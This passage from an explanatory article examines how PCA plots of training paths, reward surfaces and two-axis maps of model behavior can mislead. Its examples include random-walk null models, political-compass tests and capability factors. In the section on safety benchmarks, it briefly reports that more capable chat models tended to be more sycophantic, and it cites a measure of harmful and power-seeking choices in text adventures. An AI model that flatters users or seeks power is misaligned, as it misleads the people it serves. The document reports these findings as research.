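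$$u_t \propto \cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \lambda_k \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2}, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

Since $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the eigenvalues add up to $n^2/6$, and component $k$ holds a share of

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first component of pure noise therefore holds 61% of the variance and the second holds 15%. Together they hold 76%, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein round to 80%. These shares don't depend on the number of steps or dimensions, as long as there are many steps and many more dimensions than steps.

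Some researchers measure every checkpoint from the start of training and don't subtract the average. The pattern then has to begin at zero and is level only at the end. The waves that fit are $\sin\left((k-\tfrac12)\pi t/n\right)$, the eigenvalues add up to $n^2/2$, and the shares are

$$\frac{8}{\pi^2 (2k-1)^2}$$

so the first component alone holds 81%. Measuring from the end of training gives the same shares. A third option is to measure from the start and also scale every checkpoint to the same length, and a similar calculation covers it. For a long walk with no preferred direction, the three choices give:

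| Treatment of the checkpoints | First component | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average subtracted | 61% | 15% | 7% |
| Measured from the start or the end | 81% | 9% | 3% |
| Measured from the start, scaled to equal length | 69% | 13% | 5% |

The plot looks purposeful too. With the average subtracted, the walk's coordinates on the page are proportional to

$$x = \cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{n}\right), \qquad y = \frac12 \cos\left(\frac{2\pi t}{n}\right) = x^2 - \frac12$$

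which is a parabola. The walk sweeps from one side of the page to the other and turns around vertically exactly halfway through. Plotting the first component against the third gives an S-shaped curve, and later components give more elaborate loops. These are Lissajous figures, the curves that a point traces when it swings in two directions at different frequencies.

A random walk can look orderly under PCA because PCA fits its directions to the completed walk. Noise always moves the walk away from its starting point, and the first component points roughly from there to where the walk ended. Plotted on its top two components, a random walk in five dimensions still looks like a scribble, but one in 500 dimensions looks like a smooth arc.

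Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and its positions differed from the predicted cosines by generally less than the width of the plotted lines. The noise can be stronger in some directions than others, as long as it covers many more dimensions than there are steps. Adding momentum, which makes each step continue part of the previous one, doesn't change each principal component's share of the variance for a long walk.

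Li and colleagues subtracted the final weights from every checkpoint before applying PCA. With the same treatment, a random walk would have 90% of its variation in the first two components, or 76% if their software also subtracted the average, as PCA software usually does. Their training paths had 40% to 90% of their variation in two components, which is no evidence that training is lower-dimensional than a random walk. The least concentrated paths were spread across more dimensions than a random walk would be.

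### How real training differs from noise

A random walk can be less concentrated than this if something keeps it from drifting away. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein study a random walk in a bowl, where each step includes a pull toward the bottom. If the pull removes 1% of the distance at every step, the walk drifts outward for about 50 steps and then stays about 7 step lengths from the bottom. In a high-dimensional space, it almost never returns to the bottom and wanders over a sphere around it. The longer it wanders there, the more evenly its variance is spread over many principal components. Li and colleagues' networks may have done something similar late in training.

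A steady push has the opposite effect. Suppose that each step of length 1 includes a push of size $\mu$ in one fixed direction. Over $n$ steps, the push contributes a total squared spread of about $\mu^2 n^3/12$ and the noise contributes about $n^2/6$, so the ratio of push to noise is

$$\frac{\mu^2 n}{2}$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, the push makes up only 1% of each step's squared length. But after 1,000 steps it contributes five times as much spread as the noise, and the first component's share rises from 61% to about 93%. So a share well above the random-walk value is a sensitive sign of drift.

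Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein looked for such departures in two models, a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 and a version of ResNet-50 without batch normalization. They trained the ResNet on ImageNet for 150,000 steps, until it classified 71% of validation images correctly. They recorded every parameter at each of the first, middle and last 1,500 steps. To make PCA computationally feasible for the ResNet, they first projected its parameters onto 30,000 random dimensions, which roughly preserves the distances between the recorded points.

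ResNet-50's paths closely resembled Lissajous figures, especially early and midway through training. The variances of its components also followed the random-walk law, except that the first component was larger than predicted, especially at the end of training. On the plot, this extra drift appeared only as a slight outward turn at the tips of the parabola. At first, the linear model moved more consistently than a random walk. By the middle of training, it resembled a random walk that is pulled back toward a central point, again except for a large first component. Over all of training, both models' paths resembled random walks whose steps shrink over time.

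The ResNet learned to classify images, so its training wasn't random. But the useful movement can be a small part of each step, and the smooth arc that dominates the picture would appear even without that movement.

Some details of a path plot can still say more than its overall shape. Li and colleagues saw a kink in the path where they lowered the learning rate, and interpreted it as the network falling into a nearby minimum. A random walk whose steps suddenly shrink doesn't produce a kink. If step $t$ has length $a_t$, the second equation above becomes

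$$\lambda (u_t - u_{t-1}) = a_t^2 (u_t + u_{t+1} + \dots + u_n)$$

Smaller steps slow the dot by the same factor along both axes, so they don't change its direction. The kink is therefore better evidence that the path really changed direction than the 40% to 90% figure is that the path is simple.

### Is transformer training nearly one-dimensional?

The uncentered shares matter for a recent claim about language models. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) studies a 51-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories mixed with a task that required recalling the value paired with a codeword. Xu trained it with AdamW, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter separately. Xu saved the weights every 200 steps for 10,000 steps, measured each checkpoint's change from the starting weights, and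 chose not to subtract the average.

In each of the transformer's eight blocks, in both of two runs, the first component held between 78% and 81% of the squared displacement. A random walk treated in the same way gives 81%. With the checkpoints scaled to equal length, the first two components held about 71% and 12% for the transformer, compared with 69% and 13% for the walk. Xu calls the first component's direction the "backbone" and the path "overwhelmingly one-dimensional", but the paper doesn't make the comparison with a random walk, and without it the shares don't support calling the path one-dimensional.

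Xu also varied $\beta_2$, an AdamW setting that controls how long the sizes of past gradients affect the optimizer's updates. In five runs of 4,000 steps, the first component's share without scaling stayed between 79% and 83%. In one of those runs, the sizes of past gradients had no effect on the updates. Its weights moved more than a thousand times as far, and its accuracy on the codeword task never exceeded 0.5%. Its share without scaling was still 81.3%, so we can't use this share to tell whether training succeeded. The share after scaling fell in that run from about 69% to 53%, so $\beta_2$ does affect the path.

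Another argument in the paper compares the backbone with individual updates. Early in training, the total change over 200 steps had a cosine of 0.15 to 0.32 with the backbone, far above the 0.01 that Xu gives for unrelated directions. The updates and the backbone are not unrelated, however, because PCA computed the backbone from those same updates. In a random walk with $n$ updates, the cosine between update $t$ and the first component is about

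$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\,\cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{2n}\right)$$

For 50 updates this starts at 0.20, in the middle of Xu's range.

Xu also found that single-batch gradients had cosines of only about 0.01 with the backbone, 20 to 30 times smaller than those of the 200-step updates, and concluded that the backbone comes from how the optimizer accumulates gradients. A single step of a 10,000-step random walk has a cosine of at most 0.014 with the walk's first principal component. Adding up 200 steps multiplies this cosine by about 14, because the independent steps partly cancel while their small contributions to the first component add up. Most of the gap would therefore appear without any special effect of the optimizer.

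The individual updates give stronger evidence of drift than the path they add up to. Xu took groups of ten successive updates and measured the ratio of the spread along their strongest direction to the spread along their second-strongest. For ten perpendicular updates of equal length, this ratio would be close to 1. In 56 of 72 groups, the largest gap between consecutive directions was between the first and second, with an average ratio of 2.17. Ten updates of equal length would give that ratio if each pair had a cosine of about 0.27, so successive updates seem to share a direction.

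The shared direction changes during training. Xu computed one backbone for the first 4,000 steps and another for the remaining 6,000, and the two were 71 degrees apart. In a random walk they would be nearly perpendicular, so some of the direction persists, but not enough to make the whole path a line. Steps that point the same way for a short stretch and then turn are much like a random walk with fewer, longer steps, and the principal components of such a walk explain the same shares of variance as in any other random walk.

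Runs with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't adapt its steps to each parameter, had paths far straighter than a random walk. The first component accounted for 98% to 100% of the variance. This makes the SGD paths more one-dimensional than the AdamW paths, although Xu takes the result to mean that the structure seen under AdamW disappears. The SGD runs also learned poorly, ending with losses of 5.1 and 8.1, compared with 1.6 for AdamW. Weight decay may explain part of their straightness, since shrinking all the weights by the same proportion moves a network in a straight line toward zero.

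### Reading stages from the turns

Alignment researchers who want to know when a model acquires a new ability have looked for stages in path plots. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, an early version of the work on degeneracy and stages, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran PCA on a model's outputs instead of its weights. They call this method essential dynamics, after a similar one in molecular dynamics. At each checkpoint, they gave the model the same inputs and joined its outputs into one long vector. They kept three components, smoothed the resulting path and plotted each pair of components against each other.

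They then searched the three plots for cusps, where the curve stops and abruptly changes direction, and vertices, where it briefly behaves as if it were circling a fixed point. They used the term "form" for a moment when every plot had a cusp or a vertex. The language model had two forms, at about 7,000 and 17,700 steps. Both are close to stage boundaries that the local learning coefficient had marked, at 6,500 and 17,000 steps, but the boundaries at 900 and 8,500 steps had no form. The small transformer trained on regression problems had three forms, each at a stage boundary.

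For the language model, the first three principal components accounted for 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance. These shares are close to the 61%, 15% and 7% for a random walk with its average subtracted, so they can't rule out noise on their own. The regression model's shares were 65%, 8% and 5%, which are less like a random walk's. A random walk also has a conspicuous turn, at the tip of the parabola it traces when plotted on the first two components.

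However, a form requires more than a turn in the curve, because all three plots must have a vertex at the same point. At the midpoint of a random walk, two of the plots have one, but the plot of the first component against the third doesn't, because its S-shaped curve is straightest there. An ideal random walk would therefore fail the test at its midpoint, although smoothing and judging the plots by eye could make the difference hard to see.

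A parabola can also accurately show real stages of training. Suppose a model first moves one unit in one direction and then one unit in a perpendicular direction, with the first stage taking up 20% of the checkpoints. PCA's first component increases throughout and measures overall progress. The second increases during the first stage and decreases during the second, so it turns exactly at the boundary between them. It is still a conjecture that PCA tends to mark stage boundaries this way for paths with many stages and a lot of noise, but the example shows that a curve resembling a Lissajous figure isn't necessarily meaningless.

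The timing of the turn isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. A random walk with equal steps turns halfway through, but one whose steps shrink turns earlier, and training steps usually shrink. We can make a better null model from the checkpoints themselves by multiplying the change between each pair of successive checkpoints by 1 or −1 at random, adding the changes up again and rerunning PCA. The new path keeps the length and timing of every step but loses any consistent direction. If its plot has the same arc and turn as the original, those features of the original aren't evidence of stages. A more familiar test, which shuffles each parameter's values among the checkpoints, is too weak because it destroys the running total that produces the arc, so even a random walk would look significant.

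The same caution applies to plots that follow activations from layer to layer. Each layer of a transformer adds an update to a running total, so the activations also form a path. Even if that path were a random walk, the plot would seem to show one feature that grows steadily with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers and then fades.

The later version of the work, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, keeps the same five stages for the language model but finds them with the local learning coefficient. The separate measurements that support these stages don't depend on PCA.

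Running PCA on several training runs together makes noise less likely to look like structure. Ten random walks from the same starting point move in ten perpendicular sets of directions, so no component can hold more than about 9% of their joint variance unless one walk goes much farther than the others. A component with a large share must mostly reflect movement that the runs have in common.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues used such a joint analysis in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). They trained transformers on regression problems and varied how many different problems the training data contained. With an intermediate number, the models first behaved like ridge regression, a method that also works on new problems, and later specialized in the problems they had seen. The joint plot showed this detour. Both solutions have known formulas,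 so researchers can check for the detour by comparing a model's outputs with each solution directly, instead of inferring it from the shape of a curve.

### A simple path to one of many solutions

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) compared their data with a random-walk null model in *Progressive Cramming*. They studied "cramming", which means adjusting a single input vector until a language model with fixed weights reproduces a given text from it. They started with one token (a word or part of a word), found a vector that reproduced it, then extended the text one token at a time, starting each search from the previous solution. The successive solutions form a path through a space of up to 4,096 dimensions, but for the larger models, 30 to 100 principal components typically captured 99% of the path's variance.

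For the null, they took the lengths of the actual jumps between solutions, shuffled them and gave each jump a random direction. The following averages are for paths with the same learning rate:

| Model | Solutions on the path | Components for 99% of variance | Same, for the random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 38 | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 53 | 15.3 | 18.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 335 | 33.2 | 40.6 |
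| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,438 | 82.8 | 51.3 |

For the three smaller models, most of the apparent simplicity comes from adding up steps. The real paths needed only 11% to 18% fewer components than the random ones. Llama's path was less simple than noise. It needed only 83 of 4,096 components, but that was about 60% more than a random path needed.

Tarasov and colleagues think that Llama's path stays in one region for a while and then leaps to another, adding new directions as it goes. In a second test, which supports this, long jumps tended to follow long jumps and short jumps to follow short ones. The correlation between neighboring jumps was 0.44, and shuffling the jumps removed it. The researchers rightly treat the number of components as weaker evidence, because a walk held in a bowl can also need more components than a free one.

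They also checked whether a simple path means that there are few solutions. For the same text and starting vector, they compared solutions reached with different learning rates, all of which reproduced the text perfectly. The solutions were typically about 1.5 to 1.6 times as far from each other as from the starting point, and the average cosine between the directions from the start to each solution was only 0.04 to 0.24. The set of good solutions is therefore wide and has many dimensions, and each path covers only a thin part of it. A plot of one training path can't show what other solutions training might have reached.

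Explained variance was also a poor guide to what the vectors did. Llama couldn't reproduce the text nearly perfectly when its vectors were rebuilt from only the 83 components that held 99% of the variance, so the remaining 1% contained information that the model needed.

### Does gradient descent happen in a tiny subspace?

In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer studied the gradient at each moment instead of the path. They found that, soon after training begins, the gradient lies mostly within the few directions in which the loss curves most. In a classifier, the number of these directions is about the number of classes, so about ten for CIFAR-10. They also found that the directions stayed mostly the same for long periods, and suggested that learning itself may happen mostly in this small subspace.

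If so, training should still work when restricted to those directions. Song, Ahn and Yun tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024). When they kept only the part of each update that lay in the dominant subspace, the training loss stopped falling. When they instead removed that part, training worked about as well as before, even though that part made up most of each update. They got similar results with momentum and adaptive optimizers.

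A valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor shows how this can happen. Take the loss

$$L(x, y) = 50x^2 + 0.05y^2$$

and start at $x = 0.1$, $y = 10$. The slope is 10 across the valley, along $x$, and 1 along the floor, so 99% of the gradient's squared length points across the valley. But that direction accounts for only 0.5 of the total loss of 5.5. With a learning rate of 0.02, each step carries $x$ from 0.1 to −0.1 or back again, and it makes no progress. Meanwhile $y$ shrinks by 0.2% per step. After 1,000 steps $y$ is about 1.35 and the loss has fallen to 0.59.

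If we allow only movement along the valley floor, the loss falls to 0.59, as in the full run, whereas movement across the valley alone leaves it at 5.5. The gradient points mostly across the valley, where steps cancel out, and has only a small component along the floor, where learning happens.

PCA on the path would choose the other axis, $y$, because over those 1,000 steps $x$ stays between −0.1 and 0.1 while $y$ moves by more than 8. The first component therefore points along the floor, perpendicular to the direction that dominates the gradient. It can be correct both that gradients lie in a few directions and that the path does, even when the two sets of directions are completely different. Xu's transformer may be an example, since its backbone was nearly perpendicular to the directions of greatest curvature.

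## Reward surfaces and two-axis maps of model behavior

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from fixed examples, but in reinforcement learning a network learns from the results of its own actions. Its policy chooses actions in a game or simulation, and training makes the actions that earn rewards more likely. The total reward from one attempt, or episode, is called the return.

A reward surface plots a policy's average return over a two-dimensional slice of the network's parameter space, just as a loss plot does with the loss. A behavior map places each model according to its answers to questions or its test scores instead of its parameters, usually by projecting those results onto two axes.

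### Cliffs that random directions miss

Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, drew reward surfaces for 27 standard environments: five simple control problems such as balancing a pole, ten simulated physics tasks, mostly involving robots, and twelve Atari video games. They trained an agent in each environment with PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, and took a plane through the agent's best checkpoint, using two random directions with filter normalization. At each point on the plane, they ran the altered policy for at least 200,000 time steps and averaged the returns. A typical grid had 31 by 31 points, so one picture required nearly 200 million time steps.

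The reward surfaces for simple control problems had broad peaks that often filled the plot. Those for Atari games with rare rewards mostly had plains or noisy spikes. When Sullivan and colleagues retrained agents 18 times in each of four environments, the surfaces for each environment looked much alike.

They then plotted the return along the policy gradient, the direction in which the average return rises fastest. In many environments the return held steady or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply, a pattern they call a cliff. Plots along random directions rarely showed cliffs, as expected, because random directions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient. For a policy with 10,000 parameters, the slope along a random direction is typically about 125 times smaller than along the gradient.

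The pictures can exaggerate or hide cliffs depending on their scale. A step of 1 along the gradient has length 1, but a step of 1 along a filter-normalized direction is about as long as the vector of all the network's weights, so distances along the two axes of a plot aren't comparable. In a plot for a simulated double pendulum, the return fell much faster along the gradient than in the opposite direction. This comparison avoids the problem because both directions have the same scale.

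To find out whether cliffs affect learning, Sullivan and colleagues picked 12 checkpoints where the return fell by at least half within a distance of 0.04 along the gradient. The fall also had to be at least a quarter of the range of returns across all the checkpoints plotted for that environment. They picked 12 other checkpoints for comparison. They then trained briefly from each of the 24 and measured the average return over 1,000 episodes before and after. They did this ten times per checkpoint, with eight combinations of learning rate and amount of data per update.

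With A2C, which lacks PPO's limit on how much an update can change the policy, the return fell at the cliff checkpoints in all eight settings, by 0.3% to 8.5%. At the other checkpoints it rose in seven of the eight, by up to 4.4%. This is good evidence that the plots show something that matters to training. But part of the gap may exist because the comparison group included more poor policies with room to improve, since a policy with a very low return can't fall by a quarter of the range.

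PPO's return changed by no more than 0.4% in any setting, and Sullivan and colleagues conclude that PPO handles cliffs better. But PPO's return also hardly improved at the ordinary checkpoints, so its updates may have barely changed the policy. The test used some learning rates that nobody would normally choose, to make sure the updates reached the cliffs. The test shows that cliffs can harm learning, but not how often they do in well-tuned training.

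### Noisy scores, changing data and unequal steps

Reward surfaces have all the problems of loss plots and several more. The height of each point is an estimate from a limited number of episodes, and some games are very noisy. The standard error of the estimates averaged 0.7% of the mean return for the pole-balancing task and 65% for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. At 65%, the estimates at two neighboring points with the same true return would typically differ by about 92% of the mean, so noise alone could produce many of the spikes in that game's plot.

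The data also change from point to point on a reward surface. Every point on a loss plot is computed from the same examples, but a policy's actions determine which situations it encounters next. If a small change to the weights makes a walking robot stumble at step 300 of 1,000, the robot loses the reward for the remaining 700 steps.

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, showed that this happens often. They took 600 policies for simulated robots from three training algorithms and applied 1,000 separate single updates to each, each time starting from the original policy and using a different batch of data. For some policies, up to roughly 10% of the updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. Successful and failing policies from the same neighborhood usually collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made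 a sudden misstep.

Some policies had the same average return after an update but a very different spread of returns. In one example, a robot with a smooth neighborhood hopped upright, while another with a noisy neighborhood had a curved gait that was faster but less stable. A single number for the return would not show this difference. Rahn and colleagues drew their surfaces along two actual updates, with one update as the unit on each axis, which shows how close the training algorithm is to a drop in return.

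Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tried to steer training away from noisy neighborhoods by penalizing states where the predicted returns included extreme values. In a walking task, the standard deviation of returns after an update fell from 799 to 196, with similar average returns, but in another task it rose from 265 to 413. For some control problems, the reward surface may be rough at every scale. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, show that it can be so jagged that it has no gradient to estimate.

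Even a direct measure of a neighborhood's width involves choices. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how far 64 copies of a policy can be perturbed before a given share of them fail. Policies trained by evolution strategies had neighborhoods 2.2 to 5.7 times as wide as PPO's, depending on the definition of failure and the share that had to fail.

Rahn and colleagues also plotted returns along straight lines between policies. These lines often crossed a region of very low return when the policies came from different training runs, but almost never did when they came from the same run, even after hundreds of thousands of updates. As with loss barriers, a low-return region on a straight line doesn't rule out a curved path around it.

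Finally, parameter changes of the same size can change behavior by very different amounts. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters using either GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, or evolution strategies. Evolution strategies makes copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and scores the copies. It then moves the original model's weights toward the noise used in high-scoring copies and away from the noise used in low-scoring ones.

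On an arithmetic puzzle, GRPO raised accuracy from 20.5% to 74.5% and evolution strategies raised it to 75.1%. But GRPO moved the weights a distance of 1.00, while evolution strategies moved them 87.28. Nearly all of that longer distance is a random walk. With step size $\alpha$, $d$ parameters, $T$ updates and $N$ copies per update, the predicted distance is

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}} = 0.00075 \times \sqrt{\frac{4{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 100}{30}} \approx 87$$

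A reward plot that suits one of these models would mislead readers about the other. Along GRPO's direction, accuracy rose steeply, peaked near a distance of 1 and soon fell. A plot with points 5 units apart would miss this peak.

Hoy and colleagues found no drop in accuracy along the straight line between the two trained models, so a slice would show them in the same basin. The models still behaved differently outside their training tasks. After training on four tasks in a row, the GRPO model scored 78.3% on a test of general knowledge, up from 77.5%, while the other model's score fell to 73.8%.

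Random slices through a reward surface can also make a model look as if it can't improve further. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 noisy copies of the model per update. Partway through training, all 30 copies began to score worse than the model they were copied from at nearly every update, yet the model kept improving.

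Suppose the surface curves downward around the model, so moving in any random direction lowers the score by about 10 points. The slope adds or subtracts about 1 point, depending on whether the direction is partly uphill or partly downhill. Every altered copy of the model then scores worse than the original, but a copy that loses 9 points moved partly uphill, and one that loses 11 moved partly downhill. We can compare the copies this way because random changes to billions of weights have almost the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. Averaging the directions, weighted by their scores, cancels much of the noise and leaves a small step uphill.

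At a tenth of the distance, the curvature would subtract only 0.1 points and the slope would still contribute about 0.1, so some copies would beat the original. Dailey and colleagues did find better copies when they used less noise, but training was slower because it was harder to tell good directions from bad ones. A reward plot at the original scale would show the original model at a peak, even though some copies closer to it score higher.

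### What an axis leaves out

A reward surface shows how well a policy does but not how it does it. To compare what models do, researchers often record each model's answers to many questions or its scores on many tests. Each model is then a point with as many coordinates as there are questions or tests, and the map reduces these to one or two axes. (Researchers also make maps of a model's personas from its activations instead of its answers.)

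Suppose that one axis holds 75% of the variance among models. The other 25% lies in directions that the map leaves out. Spread is the square root of variance, so the typical leftover deviation is

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.75} = \sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$$

of the total spread. Two models at the same position on the axis therefore still differ, typically, by half as much as two models picked at random.

The unexplained variation can be much larger for a particular trait. If a trait has a correlation of $r$ with the axis, predicting it from a model's position gives a typical error of $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ times the trait's spread. The error is 44% of the spread when the correlation is 0.9, and 87% when it is 0.5.

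### Maps of political values

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) mapped the political preferences of language models. They compiled 150 proposals for US policy, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, allowing only A or B as an answer. From these choices they calculated a utility for each proposal, which measures how strongly the model favors it. They then represented each model as a list of its 150 utilities.

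Mazeika and colleagues also had the language model Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 politicians and average party representatives, then ran PCA on the models and the simulated politicians together. The first component separated left from right, and most of the models formed a tight cluster, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier reports of left-leaning answers.

The axes depend on which politicians are included, because a set with many politicians from two opposing parties is likely to vary mostly along party lines. Models that agree on the issues that divide the parties will appear close together even if they disagree on other proposals. Llama generated the positions by imitating the politicians, so a model's distance from a politician on the plot may not match its distance from the real person.

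Neither the plot's caption nor the accompanying discussion states how much of the variance the two components explain, so readers can't calculate how much the models might differ in other directions. The caption states that the axes "do not have pre-defined meanings". Mazeika and colleagues have better evidence that models resemble one another. They compared the models' full lists of utilities on a separate set of 500 outcomes, without reducing them to two dimensions, and found that more capable models had more similar preferences.

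The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, so a model that always answers A counts as indifferent instead of seeming to prefer whichever option came first. This corrects for the order of the options, but the models still had to choose one. In a separate test with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time, so the preferences measured by forced choice only partly carry over to open-ended answers.

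The political compass has axes that its designers fixed in advance. People taking the test agree or disagree with 62 propositions, strongly or not, and have no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give a position from left to right on economic issues and from libertarian to authoritarian on social ones. The designers didn't choose these axes to capture the most variance among language models, so closeness on the map is no reason to think that two models have similar views overall.

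Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier papers that gave the Political Compass Test to language models, and 10 of them used prompts to force a choice. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested never picked one of the options, and even the most compliant model gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions. Most of the invalid answers included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion, and many gave arguments for both sides.

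They then forced two models to choose, and reworded the opening question in ten ways without changing its meaning:

| Model | Position with one wording | Position with another | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | (−3.6, −5.2) | (−6.0, −3.5) | 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | (−1.5, −1.9) | (−3.2, −4.4) | 3.0 |

Each axis runs from −10 to 10. These shifts are larger than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's 2020 positions on the test's own website. However, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter with every wording, so the results support a claim about the general direction better than a claim about the exact position.

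Even the general direction depends partly on the format. When Röttger and colleagues asked the models to write short opinion pieces that took a clear stance, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition. On economic questions, about two thirds of the changes moved the models to the right. A general tendency to agree with whatever a multiple-choice question proposes could explain why all the switches were towards disagreement. If so, a model's position would depend partly on how many propositions the designers phrased from the left or the right.

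*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the compass. Although the paper concedes that fixed choices leave out much of what a model might say in open-ended answers, it argues that the test allows large-scale comparisons and that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. This agreement makes it less likely that one test's choice of topics produced the result, but it doesn't show that the models would lean the same way in ordinary writing, where Röttger and colleagues found the changes. They ran their experiments in January 2024, so current models may be more stable, but a new map needs its own test with reworded and open-ended questions.

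### One axis for capability

Benchmarks are standard tests of skills such as mathematics or coding. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether tests meant to measure safety mostly measure general ability. They collected scores on 12 capability benchmarks for 27 base models and 26 chat models, put the scores on a common scale and ran PCA on each group of models. They used each model's position on the first component as its capability score, then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

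The first component held 70.8% of the variance for the chat models. If the 12 benchmarks had been unrelated, it would have held about 21% by chance, so models that do well on one benchmark really do tend to do well on the others. Later studies found similarly dominant components with newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one for 156 models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a leaderboard from July 2026, where an entry is a model with a particular reasoning setting. The last column below applies the square-root calculation to each result:

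| Study | Models or entries | Benchmarks | Variance on one axis | Typical leftover deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, base models | 27 | 12 | 78.3% | 47% |
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 70.8% | 54% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | 50% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% | 45% |

The differences between models that capability doesn't explain matter for safety. Among the chat models Ren and colleagues studied, capability had a correlation of 0.82 with a test of ethical knowledge and 0.81 with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could raise either score by making a model more capable in general, then advertise the result as progress on safety. But capability had a correlation of −0.67 with avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so the more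 capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Capability also had a rank correlation of −0.50 with a measure of harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventures. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, the spread on this measure among equally capable models is still about 87% of the spread among all models.

The name of a trait is a poor guide to what its test measures. For example, a calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. But the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards a model for being right more often. Among chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, while that of another calibration measure was only 0.20.

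The share of variance also depends on which models are in the sample. Ren and colleagues' chat models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of the time, and such a wide range makes the capability axis look dominant. Suppose capability contributes 75 units of variance and everything else contributes 25. If we keep only models whose capability has a third of the original standard deviation, its variance falls to about 8 units. The rest stays at 25, so the capability axis now accounts for only 25% of the total. An axis that separates old models from new ones well may therefore be little help in describing how two current competitors differ.

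### Does the axis predict new scores?

Defenders of such axes argue that what matters most is how well they predict. An axis that holds 75% of the variance halves the typical error in predicting a model's scores, which is useful when running a benchmark is expensive. The research organization Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one capability index, and reports in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that the index matches models' scores very well. Epoch AI also found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, almost as high as the 0.79 within categories. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a similar scale, finds that its rankings broadly match users' experience.

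An axis can also predict results on material not used to build it. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) scored 14 models on 950 new measures. One component accounted for 80% of the variance, compared with 9% after random shuffling, and correlated at 0.95 with a separate index of the models' capability.

The same paper shows that individual conclusions can be unreliable even when predictions are good on average. When it replaced the capability index with a slightly different one, 30% of its conclusions about individual measures changed, even though the two indexes ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. The new index placed the four strongest models much closer together.

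Four of the 12 benchmarks approximate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. In a stricter test of prediction, Zhu hid one of these four at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either a single general factor or three factors. With the linear methods, which predicted best, using three factors compared with one reduced the squared error by 3.7% of the hidden benchmark's variance. With methods based on decision trees, the single factor did better. One number therefore loses little here. But the standard statistical test had supported keeping only one factor, so such tests can miss smaller differences that still help with prediction.

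Knowing that an axis predicts well also doesn't tell us why it does. Release date accounted for about half the variation in Zhu's general factor, since newer models are better at almost everything. Adjusting for release date lowered the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor on an older leaderboard mostly tracked the models' size. A statistical model that separated size from ability predicted scores on new tasks better than one that used principal components directly.

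Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for a dominant axis: one underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. In Epoch AI's own PCA, on a more varied set of benchmarks, the first component explained only about half the variance, which leaves a typical deviation 71% as large as the original. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise, but it had several Claude models at one end and several OpenAI models at the other. The Claude end corresponded to stronger performance on agentic tasks relative to vision and advanced mathematics, which roughly matches Anthropic's priorities for Claude. This is weak evidence for separate abilities. If that explanation is right, the axis will keep predicting new scores only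 for abilities that developers continue to improve together, and it may fail for a trait that few of them train or test.

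## Activations projected onto chosen directions

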